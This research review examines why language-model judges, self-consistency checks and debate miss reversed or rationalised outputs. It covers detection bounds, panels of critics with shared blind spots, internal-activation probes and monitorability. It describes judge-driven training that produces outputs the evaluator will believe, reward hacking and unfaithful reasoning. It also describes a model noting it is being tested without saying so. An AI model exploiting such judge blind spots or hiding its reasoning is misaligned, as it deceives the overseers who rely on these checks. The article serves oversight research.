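# Limits of language model judges and debate in detecting reversed or rationalised outputs

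## Producers, judges and two kinds of plausible error

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write far more text than people have time to check, so other language models now do much of the checking. One model, the producer, writes an answer, a summary or a piece of code. Another model, the judge, reads it and gives a verdict, which may be right or wrong, a score, or a preference for one of two answers. Engineers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes it as the dominant way of evaluating language models, with hundreds of documented deployments in companies' production systems.

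The verdicts are used to evaluate models, improve them and build data sets (*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025). In evaluation, a developer runs a model on a set of questions and a judge counts the good answers. In training, the verdict can become the reward. Where a program can check an output directly, as with a sum, developers can reward the model for passing the check. No such program exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so the reward still comes from a model of human preferences or from a judge, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The producer then learns to write whatever scores well.

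Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that verdicts also bear on whether a company releases a model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes an example from the safety document that Anthropic published with the model of that name. Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy. A researcher then reviewed the flagged transcripts by hand, so the assessment of the unflagged ones depended largely on the grader's verdict.

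A judge's inputs depend on who built the check. In the usual arrangements described in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a general-purpose judge gets the user's request and the answer, sometimes with a marking guide or a reference answer. A judge of summaries may also get the source document. Standard templates have no slot for the policy the producer had to follow or the tools it used. Kumar and colleagues call a judge blind when it lacks the material the output had to respect, and informed when the same judge also has that material.

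A blind judge often has only the text channel, which is the producer's written output when a checker receives nothing else from the producer or about the matter. Mason and Anand (2026) formalise this in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*. Let S be the system's internal state, including any documents it retrieved and its intermediate reasoning, and let O be the function that determines what a supervisor sees. Observation is text-only when O(S) = r, where r is the response as a string of words. The supervisor doesn't see the probabilities the model assigned to each word or the record of where a claim came from. Mason and Anand also prove, under stated assumptions, that such a string can be insufficient for telling a grounded answer from a fabricated one.

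### Reversed and rationalised outputs

In an invented clinical trial, 30% of patients on placebo relapsed within a year, compared with 20% of those on the drug. A producer summarising the trial for doctors writes that relapse rose from 20% to 30% in patients who took the drug, probably because the drug also suppresses the regulatory immune cells that normally hold the disease in check.

The sentence gets the direction wrong, but it is fluent, both percentages come from the trial, and doctors meet this kind of biology in real papers. Errors in summaries of this sort are common enough to worry about. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), an annotator scored 51 pairs of trial records and model-written summaries from one to three, where three meant fully faithful. Unsupported claims scored worst, with a mean of 1.55, and factual accuracy, which covered the numbers, averaged 2.29. The study used a single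 annotator and a small sample, and its scores do not separate reversed findings from other errors.

The relapse summary is a reversed output, meaning a fluent output that gets a direction, cause, condition or polarity backwards. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) insert such errors deliberately in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. Causality inversion swaps cause and effect, so a statement that high inflation forced the central bank to raise interest rates becomes a statement that the rate rise caused the inflation. Logic operator reversal flips a condition or an order of events, so an installation that should go ahead only for administrators goes ahead only for everyone else. Their experiments also include two related kinds of error. A crucial omission drops a detail that the answer needs, such as the word "inactive" in a database command to delete inactive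 users, which then deletes all users. An entity swap replaces the right name or number with a related but wrong one.

The biological explanation makes the relapse summary a rationalised output as well. In a rationalised output, the stated reasoning was composed to support the conclusion and neither produced nor justifies it. Suppose the producer first got the direction wrong and then supplied a mechanism to fit. The regulatory cells may well exist and restrain the disease, but they cannot explain a rise that never happened. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the same fault for chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before an answer. It calls the fault post-hoc reasoning, in which the steps justify an answer that was already fixed.

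Either fault can occur alone. Without the clause about immune cells, the summary would still be reversed, but it would contain no false reasoning. If the producer gave the correct direction but credited the drug with repairing nerve tissue, which nobody in the trial measured, the finding would be right and the reason made up. A checker needs the trial's results to catch the reversal, but to catch the made-up reason it needs information about how the producer arrived at its claim, or at least about the evidence behind the explanation.

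Shen and colleagues had two experts label 1,183 pieces of written reasoning from four models, and the labels support the separation. The experts judged the reasoning unfaithful to how the model had decided for 185 of the 790 correct answers and 204 of the 393 wrong ones. Unfaithful reasoning was more than twice as common for wrong answers, yet the experts accepted the reasoning behind nearly half of the wrong answers as faithful. They had to infer faithfulness from the text, because nobody can observe the model's actual decision process. Their category of unfaithful reasoning is also wider than rationalisation, which accounted for about 42% of the unfaithful cases. In most of the others, the steps did not connect.

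Models also produce reversal and rationalisation together without being made to. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions. One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it ignored the hemispheres and wrongly answered no again, justifying this by arguing that "south of" has little meaning between continents. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model leans towards "no" before it reasons, though they allow that the change of wording might instead change which facts it recalls.

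### Four ways to check the summary

Debate is the oldest of the model-based methods. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other before a human judge, for questions too hard for the human to settle alone. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though the paper treats whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical matter. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced repeated sampling to improve answers to arithmetic and commonsense questions. The name "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed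 with each other. It also found that model judges favour longer answers and answers in a particular position, and that GPT-4 sometimes misgraded sums it could solve.

A judge would read the relapse summary and return a verdict. Following Zheng and colleagues, it could grade the summary alone, compare it with a rival summary, or mark it against a reference written by someone who knew the result. A blind judge would have only the summary and perhaps the doctor's request, while an informed judge would also have the trial report. Any of these arrangements could suffer from a shared blind spot, a class of errors that the producer makes and the judge misses. This is easiest to imagine when both models learned from much the same text.

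A self-consistency check samples the same model several times and treats agreement as a sign of correctness. Wang and colleagues prompt the model to reason step by step, sample many chains of reasoning (40 per question in their main experiments), and keep the most common final answer. For the trial, the producer would write its summary 40 times, and the check would compare the original with the majority on whether relapse rose or fell. The method assumes that sound reasoning, however varied, converges on one answer more than faulty reasoning does. It also needs answers that a program can count, such as "rose" or "fell", rather than free-form explanations.

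In a judged debate, models argue for and against an answer and a separate judge decides. Here, one debater would defend the claim that relapse rose, including the part about immune cells, and the other would attack it. Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, the two take turns making short statements, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues remark that two sides cannot usefully debate a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, this debate would depend heavily on whether the debaters can show the judge genuine passages from the trial report.

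To see what the critic adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer and no critic replies. Debate doesn't always require the critic to object. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let it agree with the answer if it finds nothing wrong.

An external demand is a requirement whose satisfaction depends on something other than a model reading the producer's text. For the relapse summary, a short program could count the relapses in each arm of the trial data and compare the two rates with the summary. A clerk could look up the registered result, or the doctor who asked for the summary might know the trial and object. In other fields, Elasky and colleagues run code against test cases, and programs called proof checkers verify each step of a formal mathematical proof. An informed judge has the trial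 report but is not an external demand, because the verdict still comes from a model reading the summary.

### How to score a checker

From here on, a false positive is a wrong output that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. Elasky and colleagues use the terms this way. Kumar and colleagues do the opposite and count a complaint about error-free text as a false positive, so their figures need converting before they can be compared with those of Elasky and colleagues.

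The two mistakes have different consequences. If a checker accepts the relapse summary, doctors may avoid a drug that works; if it rejects a sound summary, someone has to read the trial again. Elasky and colleagues argue that, in training, accepting a wrong answer reinforces the producer's flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides this. Suppose that 90 of 100 summaries are right and ten are wrong, including the relapse summary. A judge that accepts everything scores 90% and catches no errors. A stricter judge that rejects eight of the wrong summaries and 18 of the right ones scores 80%, so it ranks lower on accuracy even though it catches most of the errors.

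| Measure | Accepts everything | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.35 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right outputs that the checker accepts and the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. Guessing gives 50% whatever the mix of right and wrong outputs. Collot and colleagues recommend it because it tracks how well a judge preserves real differences between producers. If one producer is right 90% of the time and another 80%, the stricter judge would accept 74% of the first producer's outputs and 68% of the second's, so a real gap of ten points shrinks to six. The judge that accepts everything would show no gap. The shrinkage factor, 0.6 here, is the share of right outputs accepted minus the share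 of wrong outputs accepted. Statisticians call this difference Youden's J, and balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2.

The choice of measure matters with real judges too. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The judge with 90% accuracy missed 36 of the violations, while the one with 85% accuracy missed 20.

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong outputs, so both classes count equally. For each class, precision is the share of the checker's verdicts for that class that are correct, recall is the share of the class that it finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. The stricter judge has an F1 of 0.88 on right summaries but 0.44 on wrong ones, because 18 of the 26 summaries it rejected were right. Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.66. Macro-F1 still depends on the proportion of right and wrong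 outputs. With 50 of each, the same judge with the same error rates would score 0.80.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the usual measure for checkers that return a score instead of a yes or no. The curve plots the share of right outputs accepted against the share of wrong outputs accepted as the pass mark moves. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. At 0.5 the scores are no better than guessing, and at 1.0 they separate right from wrong perfectly. Below 0.5, wrong outputs tend to score higher than right ones, as Mason and Anand found for models' own statements of confidence.

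Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters, such as a judge and a human expert, agree beyond chance. It is defined as κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random in their usual proportions. The stricter judge accepts 74 summaries and an expert would accept 90, so p_e is 0.74 × 0.90 + 0.26 × 0.10, or about 0.69. An observed agreement of 0.80 then gives a kappa of 0.35.

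Published figures show similar drops from raw agreement to kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a data set in which one rating dominated, with 80% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.59. On MT-Bench, a standard set of chat questions, Norman and colleagues found 85% agreement but a kappa of about 0.48. Ties probably explain part of that gap, since the raw figure leaves out the cases that people scored as ties. Collot and colleagues object to using kappa to choose judges. They argue that it measures consistency with another rater, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the right answers are known. The objection is weaker where expert judgement is the only standard available, because experts can be wrong too.

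## What a judge that sees only text can and cannot tell apart

How well a judge can do with text alone depends on how differently right and wrong outputs read. Let P(x) be the share of right outputs that have the text x, and Q(x) the share of wrong outputs that have it. A judge accepts x with some probability φ(x). Youden's J, its rate of accepting right outputs minus its rate of accepting wrong ones, is then

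J = Σ φ(x) [P(x) − Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible texts. J is largest for a judge that accepts every text more common among right outputs and rejects every text more common among wrong ones. For that judge it equals the sum of the positive differences P(x) − Q(x), which statisticians call the total variation distance between P and Q, or TV. No judge of the text can have a J above TV. Since balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, none can have a balanced accuracy above (TV + 1)/2 either. TV is 0 when right and wrong outputs produce the same texts equally often, and 1 when they have no text in common.

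Suppose right and wrong summaries of drug trials differ only in how often they offer a biological mechanism. 30% of the right ones do, and 60% of the wrong ones. The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups is then 0.3. A judge that rejects every summary with a mechanism accepts 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 65%. A larger model or a better prompt cannot beat that without further information.

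The bound describes the best possible judge, and a real one can do much worse. If a producer multiplies two long numbers and gets the product wrong, the question and answer are enough to show the error, so TV is 1 for that question. A judge that is bad at arithmetic may still accept the answer. More skill would help that judge, but not one whose text lacks the information needed to decide.

### One sentence in two worlds

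Now suppose the text is identical in two worlds. In world A the drug raised relapse from 20% to 30%, and in world B it lowered relapse from 30% to 20%. In both worlds the producer writes that relapse rose from 20% to 30%, which is right in A and reversed in B. Suppose also that 90% of such sentences come from worlds like A, and that the judge knows this.

P and Q now put all their weight on the same sentence, so TV and J are both 0. If the judge accepts the sentence with probability φ, its accuracy is 0.9φ + 0.1(1 − φ), or 0.1 + 0.8φ. Accuracy is highest, at 90%, when the judge accepts everything. A judge that accepts at random 90% of the time, to match the prior, is 82% accurate and still accepts 90% of the reversals. The judge could instead report a 90% chance that the sentence is right. That figure would be well calibrated, but it would be the same for every sentence, so it wouldn't identify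 any of the reversed ones.

With a prior this high, even a real clue may not change the verdict. In a batch where 90% of summaries are right, 27% of all summaries are right and include a mechanism clause, while 6% are wrong and include one. A summary with the clause therefore still has an 82% chance of being right, and a judge that aims for accuracy will accept it. A feature would change that judge's verdict only if it were more than nine times as common among wrong summaries as among right ones. The judge that rejects every summary with a mechanism clause catches 60% of the errors, but its accuracy is only 69%.

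A version of this result holds without assuming a prior. *Identifiability of Relational Queries in Multi-View Pretraining* (2026) considers two worlds that yield identical evidence but require different answers, and proves that any estimator errs at least half the time in at least one of them. A judge errs with probability 1 − φ in world A and φ in world B. These probabilities sum to one, so at least one of them must be one half or more. The paper concludes that the error can be removed only by changing what the estimator can observe, not by adding data or using a larger model.

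Asking the producer again may not help. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) constructs a task with M actions, all of them sound except one. A hidden feature of the world determines which action is bad, and the producer, which picks at random, has no access to it. With ten actions, 90% of the proposals are sound, but the paper proves that even unlimited samples contain no information about which action is bad.

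A TV of exactly zero is an extreme case. A reversed finding often appears in a longer text, where other sentences can contradict it. If the summary reports that relapse rose on the drug and then recommends the drug for preventing relapse, a careful judge can tell that something is wrong without seeing the trial report. Short answers and consistently reversed ones contain fewer such contradictions.

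### Processing the text again

Judges often work in stages, where one model summarises or scores an answer and another decides based on that summary or score. The data-processing inequality limits what these stages can achieve. If P′ and Q′ are the distributions of what the first stage passes on, then TV(P′, Q′) ≤ TV(P, Q).

This holds because a judge with the original text could do the same processing and then give the same verdict as any judge of the processed version. A judge of the original can therefore achieve any J that a judge of the processed version can. The processing may be random, as long as the randomness is independent of whether the output is right.

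Suppose the first stage only labels whether a summary offers a mechanism, and gets this wrong 10% of the time. It labels 34% of right summaries and 58% of wrong ones as offering a mechanism, so TV falls from 0.30 to 0.24. A judge that sees only these labels cannot recover the lost 0.06.

The inequality limits how much information a judge can get from the text, not how well the judge uses it. Breaking a long calculation into steps adds no information to the text, but it may let a weak judge find an error it would otherwise have missed. Interactive proofs, which helped to inspire debate, use this kind of gain. However, a stage that consults a database or draws on its own memory adds information from outside the text.

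### Mason and Anand's theorems

Mason and Anand prove two impossibility results about fabricated answers. They call a model honest, within a margin ε, if it gives the correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε when the question has one, and abstains with probability at least 1 − ε when it does not.

Their example is the question of what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model reports the conclusion in a world where the study exists, and abstains in a world where there is no such researcher. A model whose response depends only on the question has the same response probabilities in both worlds. To be honest in both, it would have to answer with probability at least 1 − ε and also abstain with probability at least 1 − ε. This is impossible when ε is below 0.5, because the two probabilities would add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than one. With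 ε = 0.1, they would add up to at least 1.8.

This representation theorem is sound, but it concerns the producer's policy, meaning its rule for turning questions into responses, and doesn't involve a judge. It would hold even if a supervisor could inspect every number inside the model, because the model has no access to the fact. The theorem also assumes the same model in both worlds. If Dr. Yamamoto did publish the study, a model may have read it in training, and its responses would then differ from those of a model trained where no study existed. Mason and Anand remark that the result still holds when the model retrieves documents, as long as the supervisor sees only text. The proof does not support that, because a retrieved document makes the response depend on the world. In their next step, they grant that a model with documents can behave differently in the two worlds.

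The learning theorem asks whether training would teach such a model to do so. A supervisor rewards its responses and has a checking budget B. If a response costs B or less to check, the supervisor sees the question, the response and the result of the check. Otherwise it sees only the question and the response. Mason and Anand then assume a plausible fabrication that costs more than B to check in both worlds, and argue as follows:

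1. The supervisor's observations of the fabrication are identical in the two worlds.
2. The reward depends only on the observations, so it is identical too.
3. The expected changes to the model's parameters are therefore identical.
4. Honesty requires the model to give the response in one world and abstain in the other, and identical changes cannot teach it that difference.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that checking takes more resources than the supervisor has. If the supervisor has the resources to look up the trial, the observations differ and the argument fails at its first step. Mason and Anand defend the assumption by treating a response as a network of claims linked by dependencies. A supervisor has to check every link, and they argue that the number of links grows faster than the number of claims. This holds for some texts, but they don't prove that it holds in general.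 If each claim depends on three others, 20 claims have 60 links and 40 claims have 120, so doubling the claims only doubles the work.

The last step is also weaker than the others. Mason and Anand verified their results in Lean, a proof checker, but the Lean proof establishes only that the parameter changes are equal. They argue informally from there to the claim that no algorithm can learn honest behaviour. A model that reads documents gets different inputs in the two worlds. It might learn, from questions whose answers are easy to check, to abstain when its documents don't support an answer, and then do the same on questions whose answers are hard to check. The theorem neither guarantees nor excludes this.

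Mason and Anand limit the result to supervision during deployment, because annotators who prepare training data can spend as long as they like on each example. This restriction is odd for a theorem about learning. They acknowledge a larger gap, which is that their proofs show what follows from the definitions, but only informal argument and experiment support the claim that real models fit those definitions.

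A lemma extends the result to a chain of judges. Each judge receives only what the previous one passed on, so its observation is a function of the previous judge's observation, as in the data-processing inequality. If the first judge cannot distinguish a fabrication from a grounded answer, no later judge can either.

In many real panels, several judges each read the original output instead. Mason and Anand exclude arrangements in which a later judge returns to the original artefact, including one they use themselves. In the mechanism example, a judge that rereads the summaries can reach the full ceiling of 0.30 instead of the 0.24 left by the faulty reports. To exceed 0.30, it would need knowledge of its own or an artefact it can do more than read, such as code it can run.

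### An experiment with entropy

A model prints only one token (a word or part of a word) at each step, but it computes a probability for every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of one bit, while a 99% to 1% split gives about 0.08 bits. Mason and Anand tested whether entropy can show which answers should be checked.

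Four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo-3 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B) each responded to 200 questions. Half the questions had answers, 20 of which were true but implausible, such as the fact that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. The other half had no answers because they asked about invented people, papers or historical events, made-up citations, or things nobody could know, such as future events. Of the 800 responses, 75.8% were acceptable, meaning correct or an appropriate refusal.

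Each checking strategy ranked the responses and sent the most suspicious 10%, 20% or 30% for verification. When a check exposed a fabrication, the system abstained. The table gives the resulting accuracy. The row for random choice is calculated from the 75.8% baseline and assumes that checking a response corrects any error in it.

| How the system chose responses to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
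|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.8% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Random choice (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| Response length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Entropy, with lookups for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Selecting responses by entropy outperformed selecting them by length by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. On the same assumption about checks, about 47 of the 80 responses selected by entropy at the lowest budget were wrong, compared with about 27 of the 80 selected by length. At the highest budget, checking the responses selected by entropy found about 115 of the 194 errors and left 79 uncorrected.

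Entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.757. This figure does not measure how well entropy separates right responses from wrong ones, because a model may answer an answerable question wrongly or sensibly decline an unanswerable one. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 in five further models, accessed through an online service that exposed only the five most likely tokens at each step.

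The paper is inconsistent about whether high or low entropy indicates fabrication. One passage says that models often fabricate with low entropy, and a caption to the measured distributions agrees. But a caption to example traces gives an entropy of about 0.13 for a common fact and high values for fabrications. The discussion of citations fits the second version. It reports that the signal inverts for citations, because models invent them fluently and with low entropy, whereas real references involve more uncertainty. An inversion makes sense only if high entropy indicates fabrication elsewhere. That reading is more likely for these questions, but anyone using entropy would have to establish the direction on their own data. The AUC can't settle it, because a researcher can reverse the direction of any score before computing the AUC.

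The text in this experiment also contained some information. The models stated higher confidence in fabrications, so their stated confidence had an AUC between 0.28 and 0.36. Reversing the score gives 0.64 to 0.72, not far below entropy. Response length alone had an AUC of 0.63, even though Mason and Anand had balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect responses within each category. The responses were hard to tell apart, but not perfectly indistinguishable like the worlds their theorems assume.

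The table also has no strategy that used a language model to read the answer and draw on its own knowledge. The closest to this was the system that marked the responses. It matched answers against a key where it could, and otherwise asked Qwen3 4B whether a response was correct or, for unanswerable questions, whether it abstained. One of the two researchers reviewed 80 of its marks and agreed with 75. The system read the same text as the other judges, but its instructions also reflected whether the question had an answer, and that information about the world was enough to make the text usable.

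Average entropy could be a poor guide to whether an output is reversed. If a 30-token sentence has an entropy of 0.1 bits at every token, and the choice between "rose" and "fell" raises the entropy at one token to 1 bit, the average moves only from 0.10 to 0.13 bits. The peak entropy would show this uncertainty better. If the producer gave the wrong direction a probability near 1, though, entropy would be low at that token too, and the peak would not reveal the error. The experiment included fabrications about things that do not exist but no planted reversals, so it does not settle either point.

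### Errors that several judges share

A judge usually knows something about the world, so the relevant distance is between right and wrong pairs of text and knowledge, which is at least as large as the distance between the texts alone. In the earlier example, the same sentence is true in one world and reversed in the other. Suppose the judge remembers the trial's result correctly 80% of the time, whatever the producer wrote, and rejects the sentence when it contradicts what the judge remembers. The judge then accepts 80% of right sentences and 20% of reversed ones, so J rises from 0 to 0.6.

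The gain depends on the judge and the producer making different mistakes. Suppose both learned about the trials from the same unreliable news reports, and the judge misremembers 80% of the trials that the producer reversed and 20% of the others. It then accepts 80% of the reversed sentences and 80% of the correct ones, so J is 0 again. If a tenth of the sentences are reversed, this judge still remembers 74% of the trials correctly.

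A short formula shows what such overlap does to a panel of critics. Let a be the share of outputs that are wrong, and let c be the share of those errors that lie in a shared blind spot, where no critic ever notices them. Each critic catches any other error with probability s, independently of the rest. One critic misses such an error with probability 1 − s, and all m critics miss it with probability (1 − s)^m. If the producer corrects whatever the critics catch and makes no new mistakes, the share of outputs that remain wrong is

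residual error = a[c + (1 − c)(1 − s)^m].

If a = 0.10, c = 0.3 and s = 0.6, one critic cuts the error rate from 10% to 5.8%, two cut it to 4.1% and three to 3.4%. As m grows, the last term vanishes and the error rate approaches its lower limit of ac, which is 3%.

Better critics of the same kind do not lower the limit. If s rises to 0.9, a single critic leaves 3.7% instead of 5.8%, but the limit is still 3%. Halving c to 0.15 halves the limit to 1.5%. To lower c, a developer has to find critics that fail on different cases, or give the critics information that the producer lacked.

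Extrapolating from a test of one critic overestimates how many errors several critics will catch. In this example, a single critic catches 42% of all errors. If every critic had that same chance of catching every error, three would leave 2.0% and ten would leave 0.04%. The true figure for ten is 3.0%, about 70 times as high. Adding critics also causes more correct outputs to be rejected. If each critic independently rejects 5% of correct outputs, and one objection is enough, three critics reject 14% of them and ten reject 40%.

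Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, is more hopeful about such panels. He models people and language models as a network in which false claims arise, spread and are sometimes criticised, and concludes that a network of imperfect agents can have a lower error rate than any of its members. He also proposes having agents criticise one another's outputs and a further agent merge the verdicts. His conclusion fits the formula, since 3.4% is well below 10%. But he gives each false claim at least a small chance of peer review, which amounts to setting c to zero if every review can catch the error. Whether c is near zero for real judges has to be tested, and probably depends on the subject and on how similar the models are.

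The formula is a simplification that can understate or overstate how well a panel works. Some errors in a real blind spot are only hard to catch, so a large enough panel will eventually find them. The formula also leaves out cases where critics persuade a producer to abandon a right answer.

### When the judge's verdict trains the producer

If a verdict serves as a reward, the judge's limits also affect what the producer learns to write. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study this problem formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Eliciting latent knowledge means training a capable system to report honestly what it has represented about the world, including things the people asking cannot observe. An answer counts as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it gives the most probable value according to the system's own model of the world. A weather system misled by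 a broken instrument can therefore give an honest answer that is wrong.

Friedl and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, a network of variables and arrows that shows what causes what, what the system can observe, and what its reward depends on. An evaluator, either a person or a model, checks each answer. The system gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. They contrast an honest system with an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe.

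If the judge makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that earns the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator. Suppose a producer's model of a trial gives an 80% chance that relapse fell. But the judge tends to trust a familiar biological story, and the producer's model gives a 70% chance that the judge will believe relapse rose. Writing "rose" earns an expected reward of 0.7 and "fell" earns 0.3, so optimal training produces a reversed output. Random mistakes do less harm because the producer can't predict them, so the honest answer may still be its best choice.

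For their second result, Friedl and colleagues suppose that the evaluator is right on every training case but errs in some situation outside the training set. Two goals then fit the training data equally well, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator, because they recommend the same answers throughout training and differ where the evaluator errs. A training method that does not favour one equally capable system over another may therefore produce a system with either goal. Their example is a model trained to predict whether code is correct, using labels from an engineer who gets every training example right but would miss subtle faults in harder code. The labels do not determine whether the model learns to predict correctness or the engineer's opinion.

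The theorem shows that training may go wrong, but it gives no probability that it will. Its main condition is that the training method does not favour any system over others that perform equally well in training. The theorem would not cover a method that favoured honest systems for some other reason, perhaps because it used evidence from inside the model. Friedl and colleagues suggest such feedback as future work. The result would also not hold if the evaluator never made a mistake in any situation, though few developers could guarantee this.

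Other assumptions make the developers' task easier. Every question is about the value of a variable, and developer and system share the same list of variables, so they never disagree about what a question means. The system is never mistaken about what it observes. The evaluator has a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only because it lacks some observations. The result about learnable mistakes holds for almost all diagrams with a single decision and a single reward, in which the best answer depends on the state of the world and the system's answer affects only its reward. Relaxing these conditions might change the proofs, but a less capable evaluator would hardly make honesty easier to train.

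### Signals from inside the model

Entropy is one of several signals a checker can take from inside the producer. Others come from activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as long lists of numbers that a model computes between reading words and writing them. Adding such a signal to the text can raise the total variation bound but cannot lower it, because a judge can always ignore the signal.

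In reward hacking, a model earns its reward by cheating on the check instead of doing the task. A successful cheat may look like ordinary good work in the output, so a judge that sees only text may miss it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. The company built probes, small classifiers that look for a pattern in the model's activations, and these detect it in real time.

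Natural language autoencoders translate activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Using this method in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers found cases in which the model represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. They corroborated these cases by independent methods.

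The descriptions are fluent text written by a model, so a reader could mistake a plausible one for a true one. Reconstructing the activation from its description gives some protection, because the activation should be harder to rebuild if the description leaves out what it encodes. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even interpretable. They support the method with tests of how informative the descriptions are and how well they agree with other techniques.

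Internal signals are also limited because they carry information about the producer, and only indirectly about the trial. Better tools would not change this. If the producer represents the correct result but writes the opposite, its activations may reveal the conflict. They might also show that an explanation played no part in reaching a conclusion, which makes them promising for detecting rationalised outputs. But if the producer misread the trial and represents the wrong direction throughout, even a perfect reading of its activations would only confirm that it wrote what it had computed.

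Limited access to token probabilities is a practical obstacle. Mason and Anand note that early commercial services returned these probabilities along with the text, while many recent reasoning models don't. Outside auditors then have to rely on the provider, because only the provider can see them. Mason and Anand consider it an open question whether a developer could train a model to produce reassuring entropy for false answers.

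The text a judge sees may also be getting less informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. For example, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team has therefore moved towards monitors that inspect activations directly, and Lindsey describes improving, evaluating and deploying them as increasingly urgent.

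## Experiments with planted reversals and omissions

To measure how often a judge misses reversed outputs, an experimenter can take correct texts, change one thing in each so that the meaning flips, and ask the judge about the results. For the drug trial, the experimenter would change "relapse fell from 30% to 20%" to "relapse rose from 20% to 30%". The experimenter already knows which version is right, so no expert has to decide. A careful experiment also includes unaltered texts, because otherwise a judge that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

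How well a judge detects a planted change depends heavily on whether it also sees the original text. If it does, it only has to find the difference and decide which version is true. Otherwise, it must first identify a possible error, which it can confirm only if its own knowledge or another passage contradicts the change.

Tests with planted errors also overstate how well judges detect natural ones. When a producer makes a reversal itself, the judge may miss it for the same reason the producer did. This is less likely when the error was inserted into a correct answer.

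### Corrupted answers and their repairs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted 2,000 errors in answers to hard questions, mainly about software, mathematics and logic. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the 500 original answers, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash made four altered versions of each, one for each type of error introduced earlier: causality inversion, logic operator reversal, entity swap and crucial omission. In one entity swap, a program that handles data tables loads the numpy library instead of pandas.

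Human annotators checked 64 of the altered answers and agreed that 92% were now wrong. They agreed for only 59% of the altered creative writing, so the main results exclude that category.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the original answers against the altered ones, it chose the original in 96.6% of causality inversions and about 99% of the other pairs. It could therefore recognise nearly all of these faults when it had the correct version for comparison, which a judge in ordinary use doesn't have.

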